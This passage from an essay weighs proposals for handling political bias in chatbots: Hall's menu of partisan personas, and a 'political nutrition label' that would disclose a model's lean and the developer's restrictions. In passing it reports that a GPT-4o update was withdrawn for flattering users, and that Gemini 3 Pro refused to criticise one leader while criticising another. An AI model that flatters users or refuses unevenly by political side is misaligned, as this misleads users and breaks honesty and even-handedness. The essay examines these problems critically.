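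Hall's main argument against quiet personalisation is that models are bad at distinguishing what people want to learn from what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Hall also cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though these left them less informed. Yet in his own survey with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best. People may want neutrality when they think about it but still prefer agreement in the moment. A menu would at least make them aware of the choice.

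Hall presents this partly as a way to comply with the American rules, which he thinks encourage companies to infer what users want. The text of the rules doesn't encourage that. It permits judgements that the user prompted or can readily see, and a slant that a chatbot silently derives from old conversations is arguably neither. If so, the exception supports his menu better than he suggests.

He sketches three designs. The chatbot could give a neutral answer and then offer a partisan one, show two partisan answers side by side, or have users choose a persona before they start. The first is the least annoying, but people may ignore the offer. The second guarantees that they see a rival view, though someone has to decide which two views to show. With the third, people may forget the persona they chose months ago and remain in an echo chamber.

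Someone also has to write the personas. Hall suggests that political groups could approve their own, that outsiders could offer them in a marketplace, or that companies could base them on published speeches and texts. Each option leaves some control with whoever approves or ranks the entries. His prototype offered five perspectives, and a reader asked why it had no social democrat or Green. People whose views mix the parties' positions, or whose country has different parties, would find the menu even less useful. Most users will probably stay with the default answer, so that answer still needs to be fair even if there is a menu. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes chatbots, and from the investment firm a16z crypto.

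### Disclosing the restrictions

Every proposal so far works better if outsiders know what the developer has done. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for each model. It would have separate entries, rather than a single score, for economic and social lean, attitudes towards the establishment, and likely sources of bias such as the training data and the people who rated the answers. They want different labels for different countries and languages.

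A good label would also list the developer's restrictions. If Google had published a rule on flyers about world leaders, anyone could have compared it with how Gemini 3 Pro behaved when it refused to criticise Xi Jinping but criticised Trump. A dated list of changes would help with refusals that appear or vanish without notice. The GSA's clause, as Will describes it, similarly requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias. The public uses many of the same models but has no right to the same notice.

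Developers can disclose only what they know. They can easily publish a written rule, but a political lean the model picked up from its training text will appear on a label only if someone has measured it, and the result will depend on the questions asked and how the answers are scored. Labels can also lead people to discount truthful arguments, as a warning about partisan bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with ChatGPT, though the arguments kept most of their persuasive effect.

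Cultural blind spots are the least likely to appear on a label, because the people who write it have to think of them first. An Indonesian who wants advice about a family dispute would learn little from a score for economic and social lean. The label would need to describe what the model assumes about families, and someone who knows Indonesian families would probably have to suggest including that.
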